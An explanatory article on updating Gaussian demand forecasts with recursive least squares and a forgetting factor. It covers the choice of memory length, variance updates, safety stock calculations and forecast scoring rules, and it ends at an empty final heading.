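# Updating Gaussian demand forecasts one observation at a time with a forgetting factor

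## Gaussian demand forecasts and how they are updated

A demand forecast estimates how much of something people will want in a coming period, such as boxes of a product next week or megawatts of electricity at six tomorrow evening. A Gaussian forecast consists of two numbers, a mean and a variance, which together specify a normal distribution (the bell curve) over the possible values of demand. The mean is the centre of the curve and the best single guess. The variance is the expected squared distance between demand and the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the spread in the same units as demand.

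A planner can work out any interval from the mean and variance. Under a normal distribution, 95% of the probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. A forecast with mean 100 and variance 25 has a standard deviation of 5, so under that forecast demand has a 95% chance of falling between 90.2 and 109.8. It has a 2% chance of exceeding 110.3, which is 2.05 standard deviations above the mean.

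Demand changes, so a mean and variance estimated from last year's data go out of date. One remedy is to update both estimates with each new observation, giving older observations progressively less weight. Recursive least squares with a forgetting factor does this with little computation and without storing past observations.

### Why planners need the variance

A shop that stocks its mean forecast will run out in about half of all periods. To run out less often, it holds extra units, called safety stock, and the number it needs depends on the spread of demand around the forecast. Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026), in *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*, examine a consumer goods company that uses the textbook rule, safety stock = Z·σ·√L. Here σ is the standard deviation of weekly forecast errors, L is the lead time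 in weeks, and Z is the number of standard deviations of protection. With a lead time of four weeks and Z = 2.05, which gives a 98% chance of not running out, the company should hold 20.5 units of safety stock if σ is 5 and 41 if σ is 10, even if the mean forecast is 100 units a week in both cases.

The square-root rule is right only if the errors of different weeks are uncorrelated, equally variable and centred on zero. Among the 153 products in the study, 50.3% had strong positive autocorrelation in their weekly errors, so one week of underforecasting tended to follow another. The spread of the total error then grows faster than √L. For 47.1% of products, the variance of the errors depended on the volume of the forecast.

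The normal distribution itself did somewhat better, with a standard test rejecting it for 30.7% of products. Among the distribution families that gave usable stock levels, Fernández-Palacios and colleagues found that the normal fitted best for 45.1% of products, just behind the more flexible beta at 48.4%. These figures are for errors summed over four weeks. Summing tends to bring errors closer to a normal distribution, so single-week errors may well fit worse. A Gaussian forecast is therefore a working approximation, decent for many products and poor for some. It is very convenient because only two numbers, the mean and the variance, need updating.

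Electricity planners need the spread for a similar reason. They must decide ahead of time which power stations to have running (unit commitment) and leave a margin in case load exceeds the mean. In *Probabilistic Load Forecasting Based on Adaptive Online Learning*, Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano (2020) say that probabilistic forecasts are essential for unit commitment. They forecast each future load as a normal distribution, given by its mean and standard deviation.

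### Drift, seasons and shocks

Energy systems change for ordinary reasons, such as wear, dirt on solar panels, and new tenants who heat a house differently (Bacher, Bergsteinsson and colleagues, 2021, *onlineforecast*). Drift is any change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and demand. It can be gradual, as with wear, or sudden, as with new tenants.

The size of forecast errors can also drift, and the variance of a Gaussian forecast should change with it. Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026), in *Beyond recency and magnitude*, compared a consumer goods company's forecast errors year by year from 2021 to 2024. For 61% of products, the errors tended to become better centred and less scattered, which the researchers attribute to learning in the forecasting process. The pandemic, by contrast, brought a sudden change. The researchers cite an industry benchmark in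 which almost half of all sales volume had extreme forecast errors at the peak in spring 2020, and they exclude that year from their data.

Seasonal change differs from other drift because it recurs. Ice cream sells better every July, and if the month is one of the model's inputs, the relation between inputs and demand stays the same. Without that input, the model tracks each summer's change as new drift, so its forecasts lag behind demand both as it rises and as it falls.

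An offline model is fitted once, on the data up to some date, and then used unchanged. An online model is updated with each observation as it arrives. Álvarez and colleagues illustrate the difference with a daily load curve that has two peaks. Both kinds of model reproduce the peaks and forecast well for a few days, until the real curve flattens. The offline model keeps forecasting two peaks, while the online model adapts. Refitting from scratch every month or so is a compromise that catches the change at the next refit but requires keeping the data and repeating the whole fit.

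Online fitting also allows a fairer assessment of accuracy. Bacher and colleagues point out that an ordinary least-squares fit to a whole period has already used the observations it appears to predict. A recursive fit predicts each observation from earlier ones only, so its errors are real forecast errors.

### Exponential weights and memory length

The forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much old observations count. Each new observation gets a weight of 1, and all earlier weights are multiplied by λ. This produces exponential weights of 1 for the newest observation, λ for the one before it, λ² for the one before that, and so on. With λ = 0.8, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and so on, and their sum approaches 5.

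The sum of the weights approaches 1/(1−λ), which is the memory length. It is 20 for λ = 0.95 and 100 for λ = 0.99. Observations older than the memory length still carry weight. With λ = 0.8, the memory length is 5, and the latest five observations hold 67% of the total weight, while older ones hold the rest. Memory length is measured in observations, so a memory of 100 covers nearly two years of weekly sales but only about four days of hourly load.

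A forecast with a short memory follows drift quickly but averages out less noise than one with a long memory. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues calculate that a company needs a record of 188 replenishment cycles, or between three and four years, to estimate a 98% service level to within two percentage points. Yet barely 15% of the products they studied had error distributions that stayed similar for three years or more. A Gaussian forecast eases this conflict because it infers the 2% tail from the variance, which can be estimated without observing many stockouts. However, the tail estimate is then only as good as the assumption that the errors are Gaussian.

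The same researchers doubt that an error's age is a good enough guide to its relevance. Errors at the company shrank unevenly, with some reversals. A recent error might reflect a disturbance that will not recur, while an old one might belong to a risk that still exists. Their method removes individual errors that distort the overall distribution, and in a simulation it met the service target with 5.1% to 22.6% less average stock than benchmark methods. This is a fair objection to exponential weights, which depend only on age, but they are simple and their update needs no history.

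### The update for a single level

Suppose that demand has one level, with no trend, season or other inputs. Let m be the mean of the current forecast, v its variance, and e the forecast error: the new observation minus m. Once the recursion has run for long enough, the update is:

- m becomes m + (1−λ)e
- v becomes λ(v + (1−λ)e²)

Each update moves the mean a fixed share of the way towards the new observation. It also multiplies the variance v by λ, then adds a term proportional to the squared error e². The variance rises only when e² is more than v/λ, so a smaller error leaves the forecast narrower than before.

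With λ = 0.8, a mean of 100 and a variance of 25, an observation of 110 gives an error of 10. The new mean is 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 102. The new variance is 0.8 × (25 + 0.2 × 100) = 36, so the standard deviation rises from 5 to 6. The table continues this example with four more invented observations.

| Observation | Forecast error e | New mean | New variance | 95% interval for the next observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
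| (start) | – | 100 | 25 | 90.2 to 109.8 |
| 110 | 10 | 102 | 36 | 90.2 to 113.8 |
| 104 | 2 | 102.4 | 29.4 | 91.8 to 113.0 |
| 98 | −4.4 | 101.5 | 26.6 | 91.4 to 111.6 |
| 125 | 23.5 | 106.2 | 109.5 | 85.7 to 126.7 |
| 108 | 1.8 | 106.6 | 88.1 | 88.2 to 125.0 |

The fourth observation, 125, lies well above the interval that preceded it. It is not yet clear whether this is a one-off or the start of a new level. The observation raises the mean by less than 5 but quadruples the variance. Even if every later forecast were exactly right, the variance would need seven more observations to fall back below 26.6.

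The squared error is multiplied by λ because the variance update uses the product of two differences: the forecast error e and the residual after updating, ε, which is the same observation minus the new mean. For a single level in the long run, ε is always λ times e, so the product is λe². In the first step above, e is 10 and ε is 8, and 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 × 8 again gives 36. Finch (2009) derives the formula step by step in *Incremental calculation of weighted mean and variance*, writing α for 1−λ.

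If the average squared forecast error holds steady, v settles at λ times that average, so v is too small as a forecast variance, by 20% when λ = 0.8 and by 1% when λ = 0.99.

The two formulas apply once the total weight has settled at 1/(1−λ). Near the start the total is smaller, so each new observation should get a larger share of it. Álvarez and colleagues therefore update the total with each observation, multiplying the old total by λ and adding 1. With λ = 0.8, the total goes from 1 to 1.8 to 2.44 and eventually approaches 5. The first observation therefore sets the mean by itself, the second gets 56% of the weight, the third gets 41%, and later ones get shares that fall towards 20%.

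### Least squares without the old data

Least squares is a method of choosing a model's coefficients to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the observations and the model. For a model with a single level, this gives the ordinary average of the observations.

Suppose sales over three weeks were 90, 100 and 110, an average of 100, and sales in the fourth week are 120. Adding all four numbers and dividing by four gives a new average of 105. Adding a quarter of the error, which is 120 − 100 = 20, to the old average also gives 105, but requires storing only the old average and the number of weeks so far.

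Recursive least squares extends the second calculation to models with several inputs, such as temperature (the electricity load case works through that form). It keeps the current coefficients and a matrix that summarises the past inputs, and discards the observations. *Recursive Estimation in Econometrics* (Pollock, 2002) derives the formula for fitting the whole sample at once from the recursion, so the two methods give identical coefficients if the starting values come from a first stretch of data. Forgetting changes only the sum that the fit minimises, in which a squared difference from k observations ago counts λᵏ times as much as the newest.

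### Origins

Legendre published least squares in 1805, and Gauss claimed in 1809 to have had the idea years before. In a brief passage in his papers of the 1820s, Gauss also showed how the estimates change when one more equation is added, which Pollock identifies as the recursive algorithm. The algorithm was neglected for almost a century and a half. Plackett rediscovered it in 1950, before computers could make much use of it, and hardly anyone noticed. Interest grew rapidly only after 1960, when Kalman, working from control theory, derived the same core algorithm as part of the more general method now called the Kalman filter.

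The fading weights have a separate history, which Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces to Robert G. Brown. In 1944 Brown was working for the US Navy on tracking submarines so that destroyers could aim their depth charges. In the early 1950s he applied the same averaging to demand for naval spare parts, and the Navy adopted it throughout its inventory systems because it needed less stored data than a moving average. The name "exponential smoothing" seems to date from Brown's work of 1959, according to Zehna (1966). Brown and Meyer (1961), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Exponential Smoothing*, connected the technique to least-squares estimates of polynomial coefficients. Brown's discounted least squares fits curves in time by minimising squared errors with weights that fade exponentially by a discount factor λ. Simple smoothing with a constant α is equivalent to this with λ =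 1−α.

Brown advised a discount factor between 0.7 and 0.9. Ledolter and Box (1976), in *Conditions for the Optimality of Exponential Smoothing Forecast Procedures*, found no empirical or theoretical support for that range, and they disliked Brown's habit of choosing the curve by eye. For IBM's daily share price, Brown had chosen a quadratic curve with a discount factor of 0.9. Its one-day-ahead forecasts had a mean squared error of 186.81, compared with 92.00 for a model whose forecasts are close to the latest price.

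They also argued that Brown's procedures were optimal only for a narrow class of processes. But Gardner reported in 2005 that exponential smoothing methods as a whole are optimal for a very general class of models, in which an unseen level changes over time and demand is that level plus noise. In the simplest of these models, the level takes a random step each period. The one-level update of the mean then gives the best available forecast, and the size of the steps relative to the noise determines the right λ.

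## One product's sales: what the forgetting factor gains and costs

Suppose a shop sells about 100 boxes of a product a week. The underlying mean moves up or down at random each week, and actual sales scatter around it. Statisticians call this a random walk observed with noise. The weekly step in the mean has variance q, and the noise has variance s². In this example, the mean typically moves by 1 box a week (q = 1) and sales scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10 boxes (s² = 100), so q/s² is 0.01.

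The shop forecasts next week's sales with the one-level update, which moves the mean forecast by 1−λ times each forecast error. For a product like this, a little algebra gives the exact loss of accuracy from any λ.

### Noise against lag

Next week's noise is unavoidable and adds s² to the expected squared error. Past noise also adds to the error, because the forecast is an average of past sales with weights 1−λ, (1−λ)λ, (1−λ)λ² and so on. The noise in this average has variance s² times the sum of the squared weights, which is s²(1−λ)/(1+λ). Together, past and future noise contribute 2s²/(1+λ).

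The rest of the error comes from movement in the mean. The forecast misses the coming step entirely, since no observation reflects it yet. It misses a share λ of the step before, because that share of the total weight still lies on older observations, then λ² of the step before that, and so on. Squaring these shares and adding them up gives q(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …), or q/(1−λ²). The expected squared forecast error is therefore:

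2s²/(1+λ) + q/(1−λ²)

Raising λ reduces the noise term and increases the lag term. The table gives both for the example product, with rounded figures.

| λ | Memory length (weeks) | Noise term | Lag term | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 133.3 | 1.3 | 134.7 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 111.1 | 2.8 | 113.9 |
| 0.905 | 10.5 | 105.0 | 5.5 | 110.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 102.6 | 10.3 | 112.8 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 101.0 | 25.3 | 126.3 |
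| 0.99 | 100 | 100.5 | 50.3 | 150.8 |

Setting the derivative of the formula to zero shows that the best λ solves (1−λ)²/λ = q/s². In the example, the best λ is about 0.905, which gives an expected squared error of 1.105s², compared with 1.508s² at λ = 0.99 and 1.347s² at λ = 0.5. When drift is slow, the best memory length is roughly the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the weekly step, here 10/1 = 10 weeks. If the mean moved twice as far each week, the best memory length would be about half as long.

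The curve is flat near its lowest point. Any λ from 0.8 to 0.95 gives a squared error within about 3% of the best, so a shop doesn't need to find 0.905 exactly. Setting λ much too high can do more harm than setting it much too low. With no memory (λ = 0), the squared error is 2s² + q, a little under twice the best value, but as λ approaches 1, the lag term grows without limit.

The same trade-off appears outside retail. *OpenTwin* (2026), a paper on simulated copies of mobile networks, bounds the tracking error of recursive least squares by a noise term proportional to 1−λ plus a lag term proportional to 1/(1−λ). The best 1−λ is proportional to the ratio of drift to noise, as it is for the slowly drifting product.

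Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, prove a bound that does not assume a random walk and covers both gradual drift and abrupt jumps. The memory length that minimises the bound gets shorter as the total movement of the coefficients grows. Nobody knows that total in advance, so they run several forgetting factors side by side and give more weight to those that have produced better forecasts. The bound contains unspecified constants, which makes it less useful for choosing a single value than the random-walk formula, though that formula gives exact values only for products that behave like a random walk.

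### Muth's result

The formula only compares one λ with another. John Muth's *Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighted Forecasts* (1960) showed that, for this kind of series, no other type of forecast does better than the best λ.

According to QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, Milton Friedman used an exponentially weighted average of past incomes to represent what people expect to earn in the long run, but justified it only informally. Muth then asked what kind of series would make that average the best possible forecast, and found the random walk with noise. With the right λ, no other weighted sum of past observations has a smaller expected squared error, and if the steps and the noise are Gaussian, no other forecast of any kind has a smaller one.

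Muth also showed that the best forecast for next week is the best forecast for every later week, because each estimates the permanent part of demand and the noise in future weeks is unpredictable. A shop that orders four weeks ahead can therefore use the same mean and λ as one that orders a week ahead, but it needs a larger variance.

The result was older than Muth knew. Lang (1987) shows in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts* that it follows from two little-read chapters of Wold's 1938 doctoral thesis. The derivation uses changes in sales from one week to the next. An unusually good week produces a rise and then a fall, so neighbouring changes are negatively correlated, while changes further apart are uncorrelated. The correlation between neighbouring changes is −1/(2 + q/s²), which determines λ.

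Calculating λ from this correlation in a shop's records is possible in principle but works badly for slowly drifting products. When q/s² is 0.01, the correlation is −0.498 and the best λ is 0.905. When q/s² is 0.04, the case QuantEcon works through numerically, the correlation is −0.490 and the best λ is 0.819. With 200 weeks of sales, the sampling error in the correlation is about 0.05, several times the difference between these two correlations. It is more practical to try different values of λ on past data and keep the one with the smallest squared forecast errors, as *Empirical safety stock estimation based on kernel and GARCH models* (Trapero, Cardós and Kourentzes, 2018) does for its demand forecasts.

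Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, give the best λ as (2 + r − √(r² + 4r))/2, where r = q/s². They derive it from the Kalman filter, which the French lockdown case uses. When applied to this model, the filter settles into exponential smoothing.

The two methods differ in the first weeks of a product's life. For the example product, starting with no information about the mean, the Kalman filter gives the fifth observation a share of 21%, while exponential weights give it 24%. Exponential weights discount the first few observations as if they were out of date, though the mean has had little time to change. The difference is largest and lasts longest for products whose mean drifts slowly.

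All this depends on a random walk describing the mean fairly well, and Ledolter and Box raised this objection to Brown's procedures. A steady trend is the simplest exception. If the mean rises by 1 box every week, a one-level forecast with λ = 0.9 settles at 10 boxes too low. Shortening the memory reduces the gap but makes the forecast noisier. Adding a trend to the model removes the gap.

### After a sudden change

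If the underlying mean jumps by D boxes and stays there, perhaps because a competitor has closed, each new observation removes a share 1−λ of the forecast's remaining bias. After k observations, the forecast is still off by Dλᵏ on average. For weekly sales, the bias halves every 6.6 observations (about a month and a half) at λ = 0.9 and every 34 (about eight months) at λ = 0.98.

The jump also temporarily raises the variance. At k observations after the jump, earlier sales carry a share λᵏ of the weight and sales since then carry 1−λᵏ. If the means of the two groups differ by D, the weighted variance exceeds the variance within the groups by D²λᵏ(1−λᵏ). This excess peaks at D²/4, when each group has half the weight, and then fades. The forgetting factor λ affects how long the rise and fall take, but not the height of the peak.

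The table shows the effect of a 30-box jump in demand when λ = 0.9. Demand is otherwise stable, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The variance comes from the one-level update in the previous section. The last two columns are approximate because they treat the variance as equal to its expected value.

| Observations since the jump | Remaining bias | Squared bias | Added variance | 95% interval | Actual coverage |
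|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 900 | 0 | ±19 | 14% |
| 1 | 27.0 | 729 | 81 | ±26 | 46% |
| 3 | 21.9 | 478 | 178 | ±32 | 85% |
| 7 | 14.3 | 206 | 225 | ±35 | 98% |
| 14 | 6.9 | 47 | 159 | ±31 | 99% |
| 28 | 1.6 | 2 | 45 | ±23 | 97% |

The intervals widen after a break, as a planner would want, but they widen late. The added variance is smaller than the squared bias until the bias has halved, and larger after that. In the first weeks, the forecast is wrong and its intervals are too narrow. Two or three months later, the forecast is nearly right but its intervals are still too wide, so the shop holds more stock than it needs.

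The trade-off formula also covers jumps in the mean. A jump of size D adds D²/(1−λ²) to the total squared error. A mean that jumps by 10 boxes about every 100 weeks, up or down at random, therefore has the same average squared error as one that moves by 1 box every week, and the best fixed λ is 0.905 for both. But when jumps are rare, a forecaster could do better by keeping a long memory in quiet periods and shortening it after a jump. The French load models with a self-adjusting forgetting factor are designed to do this.

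### Three ways to update the variance

The variance update replaces v with λv + (1−λ)x, where x measures the latest squared error. If e is the forecast error and ε is the residual after updating, three natural choices for x are e², eε and ε². Programs can easily differ in which one they use without their users noticing. In the long run ε is λ times e, so the three versions of v differ by factors of λ.

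With stable demand (q = 0), the average of e² is 2s²/(1+λ), as derived above. The long-run means of the three variances are therefore 2s²/(1+λ), 2λs²/(1+λ) and 2λ²s²/(1+λ). The table gives these means as multiples of s², along with the approximate coverage of a nominal 95% interval.

| λ | Mean of v using e² | Mean of v using eε | Mean of v using ε² | Coverage using eε | Coverage using ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
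| 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 94% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 90% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 62% | 30% |

Only the e² version gives the right forecast variance on average, because it averages the squared forecast errors. This remains true when the mean drifts, because e also includes the error caused by lag.

The eε version has the stronger theoretical basis. Suppose the forecaster fits a normal distribution to past sales by maximizing the exponentially weighted log-likelihood, which Donker van Heel and Shephard treat as one case of a general method. The fitted mean and variance are the weighted mean of past sales and their weighted variance around it, and Finch's recursion with eε reproduces that variance exactly. The recursion also avoids calculating the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which can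 lose precision because it subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers.

But this variance is only λ times the expected squared forecast error, because it measures how far past sales lie from a mean that was fitted to them, whereas next week's sales had no influence on that mean. Dividing by n instead of n−1 makes an ordinary sample variance too small for the same reason.

Used as it stands, this is a plug-in variance, meaning a forecast variance that treats the estimated mean as exact. For the random-walk product at the best λ, the expected squared error is s²/λ. This variance is λ times as large on average, which is exactly s², so it covers only the noise in next week's sales. It leaves out the uncertainty about where the mean now lies, which is 10.5 out of 110.5 in the example.

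The ε² version shrinks the error twice, and there is little reason to use it. Anyone used to judging a regression by its residuals could easily use it by mistake.

When λ is 0.98, the choice hardly affects the intervals, but when λ is 0.7, an interval based on eε misses twice as often as it should. The table's coverage figures are somewhat too high because they are calculated with the variance estimate fixed at its long-run mean. In practice the estimate fluctuates, and underestimating the variance lowers coverage more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

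### Remedies

The easiest fix is to use e² in the update or, equivalently, to divide the eε variance by λ once the recursion has settled. Either change corrects the average. Trapero and colleagues describe the e² version as a standard way to track mean squared error for safety stock.

Even after its average is corrected, the variance estimate still fluctuates. If forecast errors are independent and Gaussian, an exponentially weighted average of their squares is about as reliable as a plain average of (1+λ)/(1−λ) squares. At λ = 0.9 that is 19 squares, so the variance estimate is typically off by about a third of its value. A Student-t forecast allows for this error by using a distribution similar to the normal but with heavier tails, which get heavier as the number of observations behind the variance falls. With 19 degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 2.09 standard deviations each way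 instead of 1.96, making it 7% wider. At λ = 0.7 it would be 27% wider.

For exponential weights, this correction is only approximate. Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted*, prove that the Student-t gives exact stock levels when the mean is a plain moving average of stable Gaussian demand. Their proof requires the estimated mean and variance to be independent, and it does not carry over to exponential smoothing. *Real-time covariance estimation for the local level model* (2013) also derives a Student-t forecast, again as an approximation, for several drifting series whose noise variances and correlations are unknown.

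Another remedy is to give the mean and the variance separate forgetting factors. The best λ for the mean depends on how fast the mean drifts, but the variance may be almost constant, and it is estimated from squared errors, which are much noisier than the errors themselves. Raising the variance's factor from 0.9 to 0.98 cuts the typical error in the variance estimate from about 32% to 14%.

This has become routine in Bayesian forecasting, where the usual name is discount factors. *Bayesian Forecasting of Stock Returns on the JSE* (2023), about the Johannesburg stock exchange, uses one discount factor for the noise variance and another for the drifting coefficients. So does *Dynamic Ordering Learning in Multivariate Forecasting* (2021), which combines all three remedies. It issues a Student-t forecast with r degrees of freedom, and after each observation it multiplies its estimate of the noise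 variance by

(r + e²/f)/(r + 1)

where f is the variance that the forecast had before the observation. If e² equals f, the estimate stays put. With r = 49, an error of three standard deviations raises it by 16%. This works like a forgetting factor of r/(r+1), here 0.98. Because f already includes the uncertainty about the coefficients, the comparison of e² with f separates that uncertainty from the noise, and the next forecast adds it back.

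A long memory for the variance keeps the intervals steadier in normal times, but they give less warning after a break that something has gone wrong. In the earlier example, sales jump by 30 boxes, with λ = 0.9 for the mean and the e² update for the variance. If the variance also uses 0.9, it rises by about 250 at its peak. If it uses 0.98, it rises by only about 75 and takes 12 weeks to get there.

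### What the choice means for safety stock

Safety stock depends on the standard deviation of the forecast error. *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance* distinguishes this standard deviation from the variability of demand around its mean, and warns that confusing the two leads to the wrong stock level. If new stock arrives within a week, the example shop needs 21.5 boxes of safety stock at the best λ to have a 98% chance of not running out, and 25.2 at λ = 0.99.

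Most shops wait more than a week for an order to arrive, which makes errors in the mean more serious. If this week's estimate of the mean is 3 boxes too low, the forecast is 3 boxes too low for every week until the order arrives. These errors add up instead of cancelling, even when demand is uncorrelated from week to week. Prak and colleagues work this out for stable demand. Over a lead time of L weeks, the noise contributes Ls² to the variance of the total error, while the error in the mean contributes L² times the variance of the estimated mean, s²(1−λ)/(1+λ).

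The textbook √L rule misses most of that second part. With a four-week lead time, a shop that applies the rule to its forecast errors needs 7% more safety stock than the rule gives at λ = 0.9, 14% more at 0.8 and 20% more at 0.7. If it applies the rule to the standard deviation of demand, it needs 10%, 20% and 31% more. Prak and colleagues simulated a target of 95% with an eight-week moving average, which is as noisy as exponential smoothing with λ = 0.78. The rule achieved 92% with forecast errors and 89% with the standard deviation of demand. The simulated shop knew the true variance, and the rule falls further below the target when the shop has to estimate the variance too.

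When the mean drifts, it may also move further during the lead time. Graves (1997), in *A Single-Item Inventory Model for a Non-Stationary Demand Process*, derives the safety stock for the random-walk case with the best λ. The variance of the error over L weeks is the one-week error variance times the sum of (1 + i(1−λ))² for i from 0 to L−1. Graves later acknowledged in the *Addendum to "A Single-Item Inventory Model for a Nonstationary Demand Process"* that Wecker had found the same variance in 1979. If the best λ is 0.8, a shop needs about 50% more safety stock than the √L rule gives for a six-week lead time, and about 100% more for a ten-week lead time.

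For the example product and a four-week lead time, the variance is 582. Noise accounts for 400 of this, uncertainty about the current mean for 168, and further drift during the four weeks for 14. The shop therefore needs 49.5 boxes of safety stock for a 98% chance of not running out during the lead time. The √L rule applied to the correct one-week error gives 43.1 boxes, and the shop runs out in 3.7% of lead times instead of 2%. With the plug-in variance, the rule gives 41 boxes, and the shop runs out in 4.5%. Neither error would be obvious from a few years of records.

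The choice of λ also matters more when the lead time is longer. At λ = 0.99 the shop would need 71.8 boxes, 45% more than at the best λ, compared with 17% more when stock arrives within a week. With the longer lead time, it would need 63.8 boxes at λ = 0.5 but no more than 52 anywhere between 0.8 and 0.95, so the exact value still matters little within that range.

These figures are based on an assumed normal distribution. Trapero and colleagues tested alternatives on simulated data and on a manufacturer's sales, and found that departures from normality mattered most for short lead times. For long lead times, the bigger problem was that large errors tended to follow large errors. They preferred GARCH models in that case, which resemble the e² update but can pull the variance back towards a long-run level after a disturbance. The e² update has no such level, so its variance estimate falls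 only as the large errors lose weight.

A short memory makes the shop's orders to its supplier vary more. In the ordering rule that Graves studies, the shop orders what it has just sold, plus L times the change in its forecast, where L is the lead time. An unexpected extra box of sales therefore raises the order by 1 + L(1−λ) boxes. With a four-week lead time, that is 1.2 boxes at λ = 0.95, 1.4 at 0.905, 1.8 at 0.8 and 3 at 0.5. The choice between 0.8 and 0.95 hardly affects the shop, since its safety stock is about the same at either value, but the supplier gets steadier orders at 0.95. This is a reason to choose λ from the upper end of the range.

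## How to score a Gaussian forecaster when the data drift

The shop example had a formula for the expected squared error because it fixed the speed of the drift and the amount of noise. Nobody knows these values for real sales or electricity load, so a forecaster has to measure accuracy by replaying past data in the order they arrived.

### Forecast, observe, score, update

Each round of the replay has four steps:

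1. State the mean m and variance v of the next observation, using only information available at the time.
2. Read the observation.
3. Score m and v against it.
4. Update the coefficients and the variance.

It is easy to swap steps 3 and 4 by mistake when writing the program. The score then uses the residual after updating, ε, instead of the forecast error, e. For a single level with λ = 0.8, this makes the average squared error look 36% smaller than it is.

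*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) treats the same sequence as a game. In each round, two forecasters state their forecasts, then "reality" picks a distribution and draws the outcome from it. The distribution can change in any way between rounds, so the game allows any kind of drift.

Step 4 often has to wait for data. A shop may get its sales figures a week late, and Álvarez and colleagues issue 24 hourly load forecasts at 11 a.m. each day, before any of those loads has occurred. The replay should include the same delays. For the example product at the best λ, a one-week delay raises the expected squared error only from 110.5 to 111.5, because the mean drifts for one more week. After a 30-box jump, though, the forecast misses by the full 30 boxes for another week.

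A forecaster should also choose λ using earlier data. They can try several values on the first part of the record, keep the best, and report scores only from the later part. Álvarez and colleagues picked their settings by inspecting one dataset and used them unchanged on all seven. The other six datasets therefore test the settings on data that played no part in choosing them, while the scores on the first may be slightly too good. Tuning a single λ on the test data usually does little harm, since the error curve is flat near its lowest point, but the harm grows with each additional setting tuned this way.

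Weather inputs can exaggerate a model's accuracy much more. In the experiments of Álvarez and colleagues, the inputs for each hour include that hour's temperature, which an operator can only predict when making the forecast. Suppose load rises by 20 MW per degree, and temperature forecasts have a standard error of 2 degrees. If a model's errors have a standard deviation of 60 MW with recorded temperatures, their standard deviation with forecast temperatures is √(60² + 40²), or about 72 MW. A 95% interval based on 60 MW would then cover only about 90% of loads. Replaying the data with archived weather forecasts gives a realistic score and lets the variance update account for weather forecast errors.

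### Choosing a fair rival

Online models often look impressive because they are compared with models that are never updated. Álvarez and colleagues had load data for Dayton, Ohio, from 2004 to 2016. They trained the offline methods on one year and tested them on the rest, so some models were forecasting more than ten years after their only fit.

The example product shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose all the methods fit with the same exponential weights and differ only in when they fit.

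| When the forecaster refits | Average expected squared error over three years |
|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 188 |
| Every year | 136 |
| Every four weeks | 112 |
| Every week | 110.5 |

Weekly updating beats the model fitted once by 41%, mostly because it uses recent data. It beats refitting every four weeks by only 1.3%. This smaller gain is the better measure of what recursive updating adds, so the method is mainly a convenience here.

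Real offline models do better than the 188 suggests if they take recent loads as inputs, because their forecasts then follow the level of demand even with fixed coefficients. They are still weak baselines when the relation between inputs and demand drifts. A fair rival gets the same inputs and refits as often as its users could manage, on a window of data short enough to suit the drift. (The French lockdown case uses another yardstick, regret against a comparator that may itself change over time.)

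*Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection* (Frazier and Poskitt, 2025) uses "method" to mean a model together with its estimation procedure and choice of data. By that definition, the four rows of the table are four methods that use the same model.

### The scores

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared forecast error. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages the absolute errors as percentages of the observations. Neither uses the forecast variance. MAPE also favours low forecasts. Forecasting 100 when 110 sell gives an error of 9.1%, while forecasting 110 when 100 sell gives an error of 10%.

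Pinball loss scores one quantile at a time. Let Q be the forecast's q-quantile, the value that demand should fall below with probability q. The loss is q(y − Q) if the observation y is above Q, and (1 − q)(Q − y) if it is below. If a planner sets stock at the 90% quantile, each box short therefore adds nine times as much to the loss as each box left over.

The remaining two scores judge the whole distribution. The Gaussian log score is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the observation:

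½ ln(2πv) + e²/(2v)

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution F and a step from 0 to 1 at the observation. It is the integral of the squared difference between the two, as Zaballa, Álvarez and Mazuelas (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-task Learning for Probabilistic Load Forecasting*, define it. For a Gaussian forecast the integral has a closed form. With z = e/√v, and with Φ and φ for the standard normal distribution function and density, it is:

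√v × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

CRPS has the same units as demand and equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles. Lower is better for all these scores, though some papers reverse the sign. The table gives scores for two forecasts with mean 100, one with variance 25 and the other with variance 100.

| Score | y = 110, v = 25 | y = 110, v = 100 | y = 102, v = 25 | y = 102, v = 100 |
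|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 100 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Percentage error | 9.1% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Pinball loss, 90% quantile | 3.23 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 1.08 |
| Log score | 4.53 | 3.72 | 2.61 | 3.24 |
| CRPS | 7.26 | 6.02 | 1.48 | 2.50 |

The wide forecast scores better when sales are 110, and the narrow one when they are 102. The log score and CRPS are proper scores, which means their expected values are lowest when the forecast matches the distribution that sales are drawn from.

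The log score and the CRPS differ most after a sudden change. An error of six standard deviations adds 18 to the log score through the squared-error term, which averages 0.5 when the forecast variance is right. The CRPS for that error is only about ten times its usual average. A few hours of a crisis can therefore determine which forecaster has the better average log score over a whole year, so both scores are worth reporting.

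### What a wrong variance costs

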